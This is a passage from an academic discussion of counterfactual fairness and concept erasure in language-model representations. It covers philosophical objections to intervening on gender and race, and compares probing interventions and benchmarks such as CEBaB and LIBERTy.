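Faithfulness is a doubtful assumption for designed predictors because, as Kilbertus and colleagues noted, exact cancellations arise naturally in them. Silva's standard score is one example. Anthis and Veitch nevertheless propose using tools that enforce group measures to achieve counterfactual fairness. This works only if the tools make the predictor ignore whatever the attribute influences, and the group measure cannot show whether they did.

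### A risk score that passes one test and fails the other

Courts in the United States have used COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10, to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In data published by the news organisation ProPublica, African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to score above 5. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, used an algorithm to infer a causal graph from these data and refined it with background assumptions. In that graph, no chain of arrows leads from race to the score, so COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race, and hidden common causes account for the entire gap.

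Rho and colleagues argue that such a gap should still count as unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's output and nobody has a full list of the variables behind it. The defendant's postcode, for example, could be a hidden variable.

The passing verdict also depends on a debatable causal graph. They introduce the problem with a standard graph that includes an arrow from race to prior criminal record, because a biased judge may treat the same act more strictly depending on the defendant's race. The graph they inferred has no such arrow, and they allowed a hidden common cause wherever the algorithm did not rule one out. If race does influence criminal records and the score uses those records, the same data would support the opposite verdict.

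For age, they could not determine the size of the effects. Their 95% interval for the part of the gap due to common causes ran from −26 to +32 percentage points.

### What the data can settle

Each additional assumption narrows the answer for the edited biographies. The last column shows how many of the 100 people would have a different representation if they had been of the other gender:

| What we know | People whose representation would change |
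|---|---|
| The counts alone | 0 to 100 |
| Also that gender influences profession, without a common cause | 60 to 100 |
| Also that nobody would be a surgeon only as a woman | 60 |
| Also the structural equation and each person's background variables | 60, and which ones |

The counts settle the statistical test, apart from sampling error. They can refute a counterfactual claim only with the help of a graph.

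A graph can also show that a representation passes when no chain of arrows leads to it from the concept, as with the templates. When there is such a chain, the graph usually leaves a range of possible results. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to use incomplete knowledge of a graph to narrow that range.

Only structural equations give an answer for each individual, but Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment can fully confirm them, since infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. This gives researchers an incentive to assume more than they know, because stronger assumptions can make a fair model more accurate. When Kusner and colleagues predicted law students' first-year grades, a model that used race and sex freely had a typical error of 0.873. A fair model that assumed only a hidden variable for "knowledge" had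 an error of 0.929. A fair model with stronger assumptions, under which each grade was a sum of race, sex and noise terms, reduced the error to 0.918, though this does not show that those assumptions are true.

The test with swapped names and pronouns mostly avoids these limits, because anyone with access to a network can run the network on both versions of a text and compare the two representations. An auditor can therefore detect a case like R = A XOR U with a single pair of biographies, although no number of probes on R would detect it.

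## Whether a person's gender or race can be changed while all else stays the same

An auditor who tests a model by swapping "she" for "he" assumes that a person's gender can change while the rest of the person stays the same. Researchers make a similar assumption when they write structural equations that treat gender and profession as separate variables. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) reject this assumption in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*. They argue that many supposed effects of gender are part of what gender is. They use the word "sex", by which they mean the social grouping and not only the body. If they are right, some causal definitions of erasure compare a real person with a counterfactual person nobody can describe. The objection applies to social categories such as gender and race, but not to grammatical number, because changing "walks" to "walk" doesn't require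 a theory of society.

### What a causal graph assumes about gender

We can reconstruct the argument as four premises:

1. To ask what would have happened if a person's gender had been different, one needs a causal graph in which gender is a separate variable.
2. Such a graph is modular. Each arrow stands for its own mechanism, and changing one mechanism leaves the others, and the meaning of every variable, as they were.
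3. Gender as a social category partly consists of practices and beliefs that the graph shows as its effects, such as which careers people think suit women.
4. Changing what a category consists of can change the category.

So we cannot assume that gender stays the same if we cut or reset these "effects". A question that depends on that assumption has no definite answer.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate this with religion. Suppose a graph has arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass, belief in the resurrection, the sacraments and the authority of the Pope. If these were separate effects, we could remove them from the whole religion one at a time, and their cause would remain. We could have all Catholics attend a synagogue on Saturdays instead of Mass on Sundays, then remove the belief in the resurrection, the sacraments, the papacy and every other item. The variable "Catholic" would still have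 a value in the model, but there would be no religion for it to describe. It therefore makes no sense to ask what would happen if we changed that value.

Philosophers call such relations constitutive. A cause comes before its effect, whereas the parts of a thing make it what it is at the same moment. The two hydrogen atoms in a water molecule are parts of it, not causes of it, and if we take one away, we get a hydroxide ion instead of water with less hydrogen.

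The premise that careers are part of gender needs its own defence. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. Rejecting people for this reason is irrational and unkind, but it is not the special wrong we call discrimination. It would be discrimination if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as a type. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that gender must also be more than a bodily trait, or discrimination by gender would be no worse than the officer's dislike of earlobes.

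The example of the 100 constructed biographies relies on an assumption of the kind it is meant to criticize. In the graph where gender influences profession, setting everyone's gender to "man" lowers the share of nurses to 20%, because 20% of the men in the data are nurses. But those men chose their careers in a society that regarded nursing as women's work. A society without women could not regard it that way, so we can't infer from the data that 20% of its members would be nurses.

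The figure is easier to defend for one person in an otherwise unchanged society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can lack a constitutive feature. Their example is Clara, a Catholic who rejects the Pope and hasn't been to Mass since she was six. They object to treating a difference in outcomes between Clara and a more orthodox Catholic as the effect of Mass and papal authority alone, as if these were separate from Catholicism. Their argument is therefore weaker against a test that edits one biography than against an intervention on a whole population. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also leave open how to tell constitutive features from effects.

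### Why identical applicants are not identical

Critics of causal claims about race usually object that nobody can change a person's race in an experiment. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) considers this the wrong objection, because experimenters can get around it. In the television sketch that the title refers to, Murphy puts on white make-up to see how New Yorkers treat a white man. In audit studies, researchers send employers matching CVs with names that suggest different races.

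Kohler-Hausmann's own objection is that the applicants still differ in more than race. Suppose that a Black and a white applicant both list a high school diploma. No choice of diploma is neutral. Many American cities have neglected schools in Black neighbourhoods, so an employer may interpret the two diplomas differently. If the Black applicant's diploma comes from a well-known, mostly white school instead, the employer may make other assumptions, for example about affirmative action.

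The same thing happens when we swap the pronouns in a female nurse's biography. The text now describes a man in an occupation where most people are women, so the swap also changes whether the person's profession is unusual for their gender. If a representation encodes that feature, an eraser that gives both texts the same representation has to remove it. The swap is still useful as a test of erasure, but we can't say that it isolates gender from everything else.

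Kohler-Hausmann similarly accepts audit studies as evidence of discrimination. Her reason is that most people believe applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, rather than that the studies isolate race. On this view, an auditor who requires equal representations for two biographies is also making a moral judgement about which people a model should treat alike.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise the further problem of what to hold fixed. Their example is "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." To evaluate it, we compare Nora's world with similar worlds in which she is not Latina, but people can disagree about which worlds are similar. Someone who keeps her neighbourhood and schooling the same may reach a different answer from someone who lets them change.

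Kasirzadeh and Smart also argue that, of three common views of race, counterfactual fairness fits only the view that race is a biological attribute, which they reject as scientifically outdated. Sceptics deny that races exist, so in their view there is nothing to change. Constructivists hold that history and power relations created racial categories, which Kasirzadeh and Smart take to mean that a person's race can't be changed in this way. But they dismiss the constructivist view too quickly, because a constructivist can still ask how an employer would have treated Nora if the employer had classified her differently.

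### Changing only the perceived attribute

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, build their method on that question, proposing "a shift in focus from actual traits to perceptions of them". The experiment is then about the employer or prosecutor, and the treatment is the race that this person perceives. Whatever happened before the moment of perception counts as background, which the researcher may hold fixed. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge, as Kohler-Hausmann notes, that this means being willing to "exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events".

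In text classification, the model is the decision-maker, and the obvious cues are names, titles and pronouns. An eraser has to remove the effect of these cues on the representation, but it may leave profession, hobbies and other correlates in place. After De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted such cues, their classifiers still identified gender in about two-thirds of cases. On the perceived-attribute view, this is not a failure of erasure, because the remaining differences come from the person's earlier life.

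A language model also has no clear moment at which it first perceives gender. It may infer that someone is a woman from "husband" or from "nurse". We could treat the model's internal estimate of gender as the perceived attribute and delete that estimate, wherever it came from. But the representation would still encode the profession, so a later classifier could infer gender from it again.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, object that perceiving someone's race involves more than noticing skin colour or ancestry. They cite experiments in which names associated with Black Americans also triggered beliefs about social class and criminal records. In another study they cite, people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black. Researchers who adjust for class and criminal record to isolate "perceived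 race" may therefore be removing part of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think deciding which beliefs to equalize is a moral choice, though many studies present it as a statistical one.

Erasure involves the same choice. Suppose a biography mentions night shifts on a hospital ward but no job title, and a model tends to infer "nurse" from "she" and "surgeon" from "he". Swapping the pronoun then changes the model's profession feature as well as its gender feature. An eraser fitted to such pairs has to remove the inferred profession, although it may keep one stated in the text. If the auditor instead holds the whole profession feature fixed, the stereotype remains. Pairs with swapped names, such as those in the CausaLM experiments, may also differ in perceived class.

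*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) defends audit studies without replacing race with perceived race. An employer's perception today can't explain why an applicant had fewer opportunities to gain qualifications years ago, so a causal graph that includes effects on both qualifications and hiring still needs a variable for race. Weinberger says that the experimenter manipulates a signal of race, such as the name on a CV. The name is informative only because employers treat it as a sign of race, which is compatible with race being socially constructed. This account fits experiments that swap names and pronouns well. But an auditor still has to argue that a name signals race and not class, and Weinberger agrees that this is partly a sociological and moral question.

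### Splitting the category into parts

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, accept that race is socially constructed and use this to treat it as a bundle of elements, so that a researcher can study an element that an experiment can change. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status as examples of these elements. An experimenter cannot assign someone a race but can change the address or dialect in an application.

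This turns one concept to erase into several. An auditor needs a label for each part, and a linear eraser may have to delete at least one direction for each. Whether an edit succeeds also depends on which parts are included. Deleting the gender coordinate from the 100 biographies succeeds if the bundle for gender contains only names and pronouns, but fails if it also contains profession. In that case, a successful eraser would have to remove the information a profession classifier needs.

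Erasing each part separately can also leave the category detectable. Suppose that employers assign people to a certain ethnic group only if they have a particular accent and live in a particular neighbourhood. Among 100 people, 25 have each combination, and an edited representation R takes these values:

| | Lives in the neighbourhood | Lives elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Has the accent | 1 | 0 |
| Does not have the accent | 0 | 1 |

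R contains no information about accent, because it is 1 for half of the people with the accent and half of those without it. The same is true of neighbourhood. But half of the people with R = 1 belong to the group, and nobody with R = 0 does, so R carries 0.31 bits of information about membership. An auditor would have to test for the combination of accent and neighbourhood as well as for each separately.

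Kohler-Hausmann also objects that the bundle metaphor suggests the category as a whole keeps its causal powers when someone changes one of the sticks, whereas a category may have those powers because of its parts and how they fit together. Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, endorses Sen and Wasow's approach but suspects that such experiments change the conditions under which people encounter race, and not race itself or its parts. Changing those conditions may be enough for an audit of a particular model, since the auditor wants to know how the model responds to an address or a dialect, but it is not enough to show that the model ignores race.

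### Treating the graph as a conjecture

In a footnote, Silva dismisses as a "zombie" the argument that no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause because race has many constitutive aspects and an intervention on all of them may not exist. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a somewhat different argument. They doubt that the aspects keep their meaning when separated, which would remain a problem even if we could intervene on all of them at once.

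Silva's more useful reply is that the untestable parts of causal models are, in the words of the original paper on counterfactual fairness, "conjectures formulated according to the best of our knowledge". New data can lead researchers to revise them. Silva also treats the choice of protected attributes as a value judgement that people have to make before any algorithm runs.

For erasure, this means that an auditor should publish the graph and present the verdict as conditional on it. Someone who thinks that templates produced the link between gender and profession can then redraw an arrow and get a different verdict. This handles disagreements about arrows well, but the constitutive objection is about the variables. If gender and profession are not separate things, we could merge them into one variable with four values (woman nurse, woman surgeon, man nurse and man surgeon). But the merged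 variable doesn't determine whether a woman nurse's counterpart is a man nurse or a man surgeon, and the counterfactual definition depends on which it is.

*Causal Agnosticism About Race* recommends suspending judgement on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causes often aren't met for race. An auditor who accepts this advice can still measure leakage and report how a model responds to edited text.

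### Labels without counterfactuals

Measuring leakage requires no imaginary person, so the statistical view avoids the problem of the ill-defined change.

The constitutive objection partly supports the statistical view. Kohler-Hausmann calls it "nonsensical" to treat practices that constitute race as race-neutral. By the same reasoning, a representation that keeps profession and loses only pronouns is not neutral about gender. But full independence also removes accidental correlates, such as the template someone used to write a biography, and these have nothing to do with what gender means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also say that acting on a constitutive feature is not always wrong.

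The statistical view still requires deciding what the category is, because somebody has to produce the labels. In a case that Kohler-Hausmann describes, the United States government accused a North Carolina sheriff of targeting Hispanic drivers. Its expert had hired two observers to watch traffic, count the drivers who broke the law and note who looked Hispanic. The judge excluded this evidence partly because the observers had used no stated standard for who counted as Hispanic. A leakage figure also depends on how the labels were made. In one of Kumar and colleagues' datasets, the label for an author's race was a guess based on the author's words and location, so a probe at chance would show only that the probe could not recover that guess.

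Whether an eraser passes a test for removing gender can depend on which gender label the test uses. Suppose a dataset labels 50 people as women and 50 as men based on their first names, but ten of those labeled as men describe themselves as women. An edited representation has the value 1 for those ten people and for ten of the people labeled as women, and 0 for everyone else. Because the value is 1 for a fifth of each labeled group, the representation contains no information about the recorded label. But everyone with the value 1 describes herself as a woman, and a probe for the recorded label would not detect this.

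## How far counterfactual tests on representations can be trusted

Counterfactual tests mainly check whether an edited representation behaves like the representation of an input that someone has actually changed. Some edits remove a concept, as INLP and LEACE do, and others switch it to another value. Grammatical number is useful for testing these edits because people agree on how a sentence about one boy would read if it were about several. Researchers can therefore use it without first settling what gender or race is.

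### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared six intervention methods on BERT. The model had to fill the gap in sentences such as "The boy with the keys … the door", where "locks" is right and "lock" is wrong. The target concept was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the control concept was the grammatical number of the noun just before the gap ("keys").

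They judged each edit with what they call validation probes, which give a probability for each value of a concept. Let δ be the total variation distance between two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If an edit should make the subject plural, the goal is a probability of 100% for "plural", and

completeness = 1 − δ(probe's answer, goal).

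A probe that gives "plural" 90% after the edit therefore yields a completeness of 0.9. If an edit should remove number altogether, the goal is 50% for each value, and completeness is 1 − 2δ, so that the scale still runs from 0 to 1. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's answer about the control concept, as a share of the largest possible change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S,

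2CS / (C + S),

which is low whenever either of them is low. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but it does not get a good reliability score.

In ordinary text, the subject's grammatical number is correlated with that of the other noun. In test sentences with such a noun before the gap, the noun is plural for 14% of singular subjects and 29% of plural ones. A probe for the subject's number could therefore rely partly on the other noun, a weakness that Kumar and colleagues identified in probes. To prevent this, Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on separate sentences, selected so that the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were independent. They left the correlation in the data for fitting the edits because users of these methods often cannot remove it.

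The results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength, were:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Switches, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Switches, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
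| RLACE | Removes, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep, a method from 2021, uses the same trained classifiers as INLP. If the first coordinate of the vector (3, 2) encodes grammatical number, INLP changes the vector to (0, 2), while AlterRep at a strength of 1 changes it to (−3, 2). The three nonlinear methods train a small neural network to predict grammatical number, then alter the vector within fixed limits until the network predicts the other value. They were the most reliable methods in BERT's first nine layers, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three. The removal methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

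AlterRep also changed BERT's behaviour. Unedited BERT chose the right verb form in 98.6% of cases, but at most strengths of AlterRep its accuracy dropped almost to zero, as expected if BERT treats singular subjects as plural and plural ones as singular.

Canby and colleagues use these results to answer Kumar and colleagues, whose evidence against INLP had cast doubt on the whole practice of editing a concept to see whether a model uses it. They reply that earlier critics tested only linear removal and asked whether someone could retrain a model to use the concept, not whether the existing model already uses it.

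This reply is only partly convincing. Kumar and colleagues did test INLP on frozen classifiers. Their main concern was damage to correlated features, which selectivity measures. On selectivity, AlterRep did slightly worse than INLP, and the nonlinear methods did much worse. Switching a concept does better than removing it only on completeness. The results are a good reason to prefer AlterRep to INLP for finding out whether BERT uses number, but they do not show that switching a concept leaves correlated features intact.

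### Editing without a probe

Switching has since been tried on larger models. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, propose a method called HDMI, which relies on the model's own output instead of a trained probe. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and HDMI moves the representation so that the desired word gains on the current one. In the last layer, the score of a word is w · h + b, where w and b belong to the word and h is the representation. The direction for changing "is" to "are" is therefore

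w_are − w_is.

Khorasani and colleagues prove that no other step of the same length widens the gap between the two scores more. Raising the score of "are" can fail because the score of "is" may rise more.

In a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with sentences from the same collection, HDMI had a completeness of 0.94, a selectivity of 0.81 and a reliability of 0.87. AlterRep was about as complete (0.95) but less selective (0.65), so its reliability was 0.77. But in one of the other grammatical tests on the same model, HDMI's reliability was 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM.

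HDMI selects its direction to change the next word, so a changed word is no evidence that the model normally uses grammatical number to select its verbs. A separate probe for number also detects the change, which is more informative. The comparison includes no removal method, so it doesn't show whether removal would do as badly on Llama as it did on BERT.

### No sentence without a number

Canby and colleagues suggest that AlterRep and INLP get such different scores with the same classifiers because every English subject has a number. If we switch "boy" to plural in the representation, the result should resemble the representation of a sentence about boys. But if we delete the number, there is no sentence whose representation the result should resemble. The validation probes were not trained on such vectors, so their outputs may be arbitrary. Canby and colleagues conclude that the problem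 is probably the idea of removing a concept rather than any particular method.

But a probe can give an arbitrary answer even when no information about number remains. A completeness of 0.33 means that the probe gave one of the two numbers a probability of about 83% on average, and the score does not depend on whether that number was correct. Suppose an eraser mapped every sentence to the same vector, and the probe always gave "singular" a probability of 83%. Completeness would still be about 0.33, although no information would remain.

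The goal of 50% for each value also puts removal at a disadvantage. In the test set, 69.8% of the subjects are singular. If a probe responded to a perfectly erased vector by falling back on this base rate, completeness would be 1 − 2 × 0.198, or about 0.60. Even with perfect selectivity, the eraser's reliability would then be only 0.75, which is below AlterRep's 0.83. (The base rate does not explain the whole result, since INLP and RLACE scored well below 0.60.)

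Canby and colleagues defend the 50% goal by arguing that a validation probe should measure what the model encodes, and that a model that doesn't encode number should not favour either value. They accept that the base rate is the right goal when the purpose is to hide a concept and someone trains a new probe on the edited vectors. They add that their own probes were never trained on edited vectors, so there is no reason to expect them to return the base rate. By the same reasoning, there is no reason to expect them to return 50% either.

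The comparison is therefore unfair to removal when used to measure how much information is left. It is fairer for Canby and colleagues' purpose, because BERT has never processed vectors without a number either, and researchers learn little from its response to them if that response is arbitrary.

Switching can produce unnatural vectors, as can the other interventions that Grant and colleagues examined. They mention experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15. Moving a vector far enough towards "plural" can make a probe classify it as plural with certainty, so AlterRep's perfect completeness does not prove that its vectors resemble those of real plural sentences.

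### Turning edited representations back into text

Another way to find out what an edit did is to convert the edited vector back into text. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2025) does this with short biographies from *Bias in Bios*. The decoder writes a first guess, encodes it, compares the result with the edited vector and revises the text, up to 20 times.

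They tried LEACE, MiMiC (here used to make one gender's vectors resemble the other's) and MiMiC+, which then pushes the vectors further in the same direction. Annotators judged the gender of the person described in 100 texts before and after each edit. *Intervention Lens* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the full counts, which include the following:

| Edit | Before: male, female, unclear | After: male, female, unclear |
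|---|---|---|
| MiMiC, women to men | 3, 97, 0 | 82, 17, 1 |
| MiMiC, men to women | 90, 10, 0 | 9, 86, 5 |
| LEACE on women | 11, 85, 4 | 66, 26, 8 |
| LEACE on men | 92, 5, 3 | 64, 32, 4 |

MiMiC usually produced the intended gender. LEACE nearly always produced a text that indicated a gender, but women's and men's biographies ended up with almost the same mix, about two-thirds of them male, so guessing the original gender from the decoded text would work little better than chance. The decoder had learned from natural biographies, which nearly always indicate a gender, so it wrote "he" or "she" even when the vector contained little information about gender. Canby and colleagues' probes may have made confident predictions about number for the same reason.

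The decoded texts also show which stereotypes change along with gender. Avitan and colleagues decoded 7,578 men's and 6,982 women's biographies with and without each edit and looked for the words whose frequency changed most. When MiMiC changed men to women, "maternal" and "domestic" became more common, while "enterprise" and "hardware" became less common. In the other direction, "developer" and "managers" became more common, while "caring" and "classrooms" became less common. Doctors whose gender was changed from male to female often lost the title "Dr." and got "Ms" instead. Even LEACE made "babies" and "compassion" rarer in women's biographies and "authority" more common.

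In one example, MiMiC changed a male children's doctor into a woman, and his certification by the American Board of Pediatrics became certification by an academy of nurse practitioners. In another, the edit should have changed a nurse called Naomi into a man. The decoded text changed a correlate of gender, turning her master's degree in nursing into one in cardiology, but still called her "she".

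The word lists are weaker evidence than these examples suggest. They rank words by relative change and include words that occur as few as five times, so a few biographies can put a word near the top. They also contain meaningless entries, such as "kau" and a ten-digit number. The decoder changes places and numbers even without an edit, and the comparison with unedited vectors corrects for this only on average.

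Nor can decoding tell us whether a change was a mistake, because, as with MUtE's pairs, that depends on whether gender influences profession.

Decoded texts can be useful even if they are inaccurate. Avitan and colleagues added them to the training data of a profession classifier and measured its gender gap in recognizing professions. MiMiC+ reduced the typical gap from 14.3 to 10.6 percentage points. Deleting words that indicate gender reduced it to 11.2 points, and MiMiC and LEACE did worse than deletion. But MiMiC+ was also the edit that overused stereotypes, so its success in training is little evidence of its accuracy as a counterfactual.

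### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

None of the tests so far compares an edited representation with the representation of an input that someone actually changed. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison possible by paying people to rewrite the restaurant reviews that Guerner and colleagues later used. Each rewrite changes what a review says about one aspect, such as the food, and leaves everything else the same. The new value can be positive, negative or "unknown", meaning the review no longer mentions that aspect. The dataset grew from 2,299 original reviews to 15,089 texts, and five people checked the labels of every rewrite.

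Suppose a classifier predicts the star rating of a review. The true effect of changing the review is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the rewritten and original text, as in the CausaLM experiments. An explanation method has to predict this difference without access to the rewritten review. Its error is the distance between its prediction and the true effect, averaged over all pairs of original and rewritten reviews.

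An example from Abraham and colleagues shows why removal methods struggle with this task. A review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, and people give it four stars. The rating drops to two stars if the review is rewritten to call the lobster terrible, and to three if it is rewritten to leave the lobster out. INLP uses neither the current value of the concept nor the new one, so it has to predict the same effect for both rewrites. For a classifier that agrees with these ratings, the true effects are drops of two stars and one star, so at least one of INLP's predictions must be wrong by half a star or more.

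Abraham and colleagues tested six methods, including INLP and CausaLM, and found that most could not beat a simple baseline. The baseline finds another real review that has the labels the rewritten review should have, and uses the classifier's output for that review without examining the classifier's representations.

The "unknown" label also limits Canby and colleagues' explanation. A review need not mention the food, whereas an English subject must have a number. The erased representation of the lobster review therefore has a natural counterpart, the representation of the same review without the lobster. Scoring an eraser only against rewrites of this kind would be a fairer test of removal than testing how well it predicts the effect of a rewrite that calls the food terrible.

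### Counterfactuals from a known causal model

Human rewriters decide for themselves what it means to keep everything else the same. *LIBERTy*, a benchmark from January 2026, replaces their judgement with equations. Its three datasets consist of interviews with nurses about workplace violence, patients' descriptions of their symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. In each, the equations specify how the concepts influence one another, and random noise terms account for the remaining variation. GPT-4o then writes a text from the concept values, a template and a short description of the person.

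The benchmark produces counterfactuals using Pearl's method, changing one concept and recomputing whatever depends on it while keeping the noise terms fixed. GPT-4o then writes a new text from the same template and description, always choosing the most likely next word so that it adds no new randomness.

For nurses, the equation for the hospital department D is

D = round(0.5G + 0.4R + 0.4 + ε),

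where G is 1 for men and 0 for women, R is a number that stands for race, and ε is the noise. The result is then limited to the range from 0 to 3, where 1 stands for intensive care and 2 for psychiatry. Take a man with R = 0 and ε = 0.7. The sum is 1.6, which rounds to 2, so he works in psychiatry. As a woman the same person would have a sum of 1.1 and work in intensive care. One of the published pairs contains this very change. James, a psychiatric nurse, becomes a woman who works in intensive care, whereas someone who merely replaced his name and pronouns would have left the department alone.

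The table shows how well different methods predicted the true effects. The last column shows how often each method correctly identified which of two concept changes affected the model's output more. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error, all datasets | Error, disease data | Correct order, disease data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on a fine-tuned model's representations | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
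| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Matching on a pre-trained model's representations | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| LEACE | – | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching finds the three most similar existing texts that have the new concept value and uses the model's output for them. LEACE did much worse than any kind of matching. Its figures are averages over three models and the others over five, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

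*LIBERTy* tests LEACE only on the disease data, on the grounds that erasure is ill-defined for concepts without an absent value, such as gender. But even for headaches, which a patient can lack, LEACE moves every vector to the overall average along the direction it deletes, which does not produce the representation of a patient without a headache. If 30% of the patients had headaches, this point would be 30% of the way from the average patient without a headache to the average patient with one. The benchmark compares the effect of this partial move with that of a complete change, so some of LEACE's error comes from the comparison and does not show that LEACE found the wrong direction.

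Counterfactuals written by a language model also did badly, although they had been the best method in earlier work on CEBaB. *LIBERTy* attributes the earlier result to CEBaB's use of human rewrites. Language models edit texts much as people do, so they can score well on a benchmark of human edits even if they get the causal effects wrong.

An experiment on the applicants' statements makes this plausible explanation less convincing. The error was 0.54 when the prompt told the language model to keep all other concepts fixed, and 0.57 when the prompt let the changed concept affect the others, as the causal model requires. Ignoring these effects therefore cannot be the main reason for the poor results. Matching also has the advantage of using texts from the same causal model, which the language model had never seen.

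*LIBERTy*'s counterfactuals are exact only relative to its equations, and GPT-4o does not always express the concept values clearly. Annotators found or could infer 94.2% of the values on average, but only 84.7% in the applicants' statements.

### Fixing the counterfactual in advance

All of these tests require someone to decide beforehand what should change along with the concept. Canby and colleagues decided that the noun before the gap should keep its number, and HDMI requires someone to specify which word should replace the current one. CEBaB's rewriters were told to leave other aspects alone, while *LIBERTy*'s equations determine which other concepts change as a result. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes another benchmark, MIB, which assigns a fixed counterfactual input to each original so that all methods are tested on the same pairs. Decoding an edited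 vector into text postpones the decision, but someone still has to judge whether the doctor's certification should have changed.

A good score therefore shows that an edit agrees with a particular choice of counterfactual. An edit that changes James's gender but leaves him in psychiatry is right by the rule that CEBaB gives its rewriters and wrong by *LIBERTy*'s equations, and no further measurement of the model can settle which standard to use. For grammatical number, hardly anyone would dispute the choice, so AlterRep's success with verbs is good evidence about verbs, but not about whether an edit to gender should also change a person's profession.

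## Which definition an audit should adopt

An auditor cannot learn from a model whether James should stay in psychiatry when his gender changes. The auditor has to choose a definition according to what the audit is for. Four purposes are common:

| Purpose | Definition that fits best |
|---|---|
| Keeping others from inferring a protected attribute | Nothing predicts the concept |
| Detecting discrimination in decisions | Paired inputs for unequal treatment, permitted paths for unequal outcomes |
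| Explaining whether a model uses a concept | Concept-causal features, with the test extended to the model's output |
| Staying accurate when correlations shift | Paired inputs, with the unstable correlate held fixed |

### Keeping others from inferring gender

A company that shares representations should use the strong statistical definition, because it cannot control what its customers look for in them. The auditor should therefore train several kinds of new probe on the edited vectors, as an attacker would, and report the result of the most successful one.

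Average accuracy can hide serious leaks. Suppose 2 in 100 edited biographies reveal gender with certainty and the other 98 reveal nothing. The best probe is right 51% of the time, only one point above chance, but it can determine two people's gender with certainty. An auditor should also report how many people's gender a probe predicts with high confidence.

The strongest objection to this definition is that the data-processing bound makes it impossible to satisfy whenever profession has to stay recoverable. An auditor could instead require only that the representation reveal no more about gender than profession does. This is reasonable if the recipients will know everyone's profession anyway. Otherwise, calling the representation private would be misleading, because it still lets them identify the gender of 80 of the 100 people in the constructed biographies.

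A company whose customers need only professions can send them the profession labels, which leak only the same 0.28 bits. If it wants to support tasks it cannot foresee, it has to give up some privacy or some usefulness, whichever definition it adopts.

### Unequal treatment and unequal impact

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act prohibits job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of such an attribute. It resembles the paired-input test, since both compare the treatment an applicant received with the treatment she would have received if, for example, she were a man.

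Disparate impact concerns practices that look neutral but disadvantage a group. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) describes how such a case proceeds. The plaintiff first shows unequal outcomes, often with the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff's showing resembles the statistical definition applied to decisions, and the employer's defense resembles a list of permitted paths.

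Suppose a hospital interviews all the surgeons among the 100 people and none of the nurses. Swapping the applicants' names and pronouns would change no decision, but the hospital interviews 80% of the men and 20% of the women, a ratio of 0.25. If the vacancy is for a surgeon, the hospital has a good defence for this gap. If it is for a manager, the hospital would need evidence that surgeons do that job better.

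The paired test does not match disparate treatment when intent matters. A hospital that rejects nurses because it wants fewer women discriminates intentionally, although swapping the names on CVs would not reveal it. A decision that changes with the name shows that the name had an effect, but does not show that anyone intended it. Since 1991 Title VII has also made it unlawful for sex to be a motivating factor in a decision, even if other factors motivated it too. A decision can therefore be unlawful even if it is the same for both versions of a CV.

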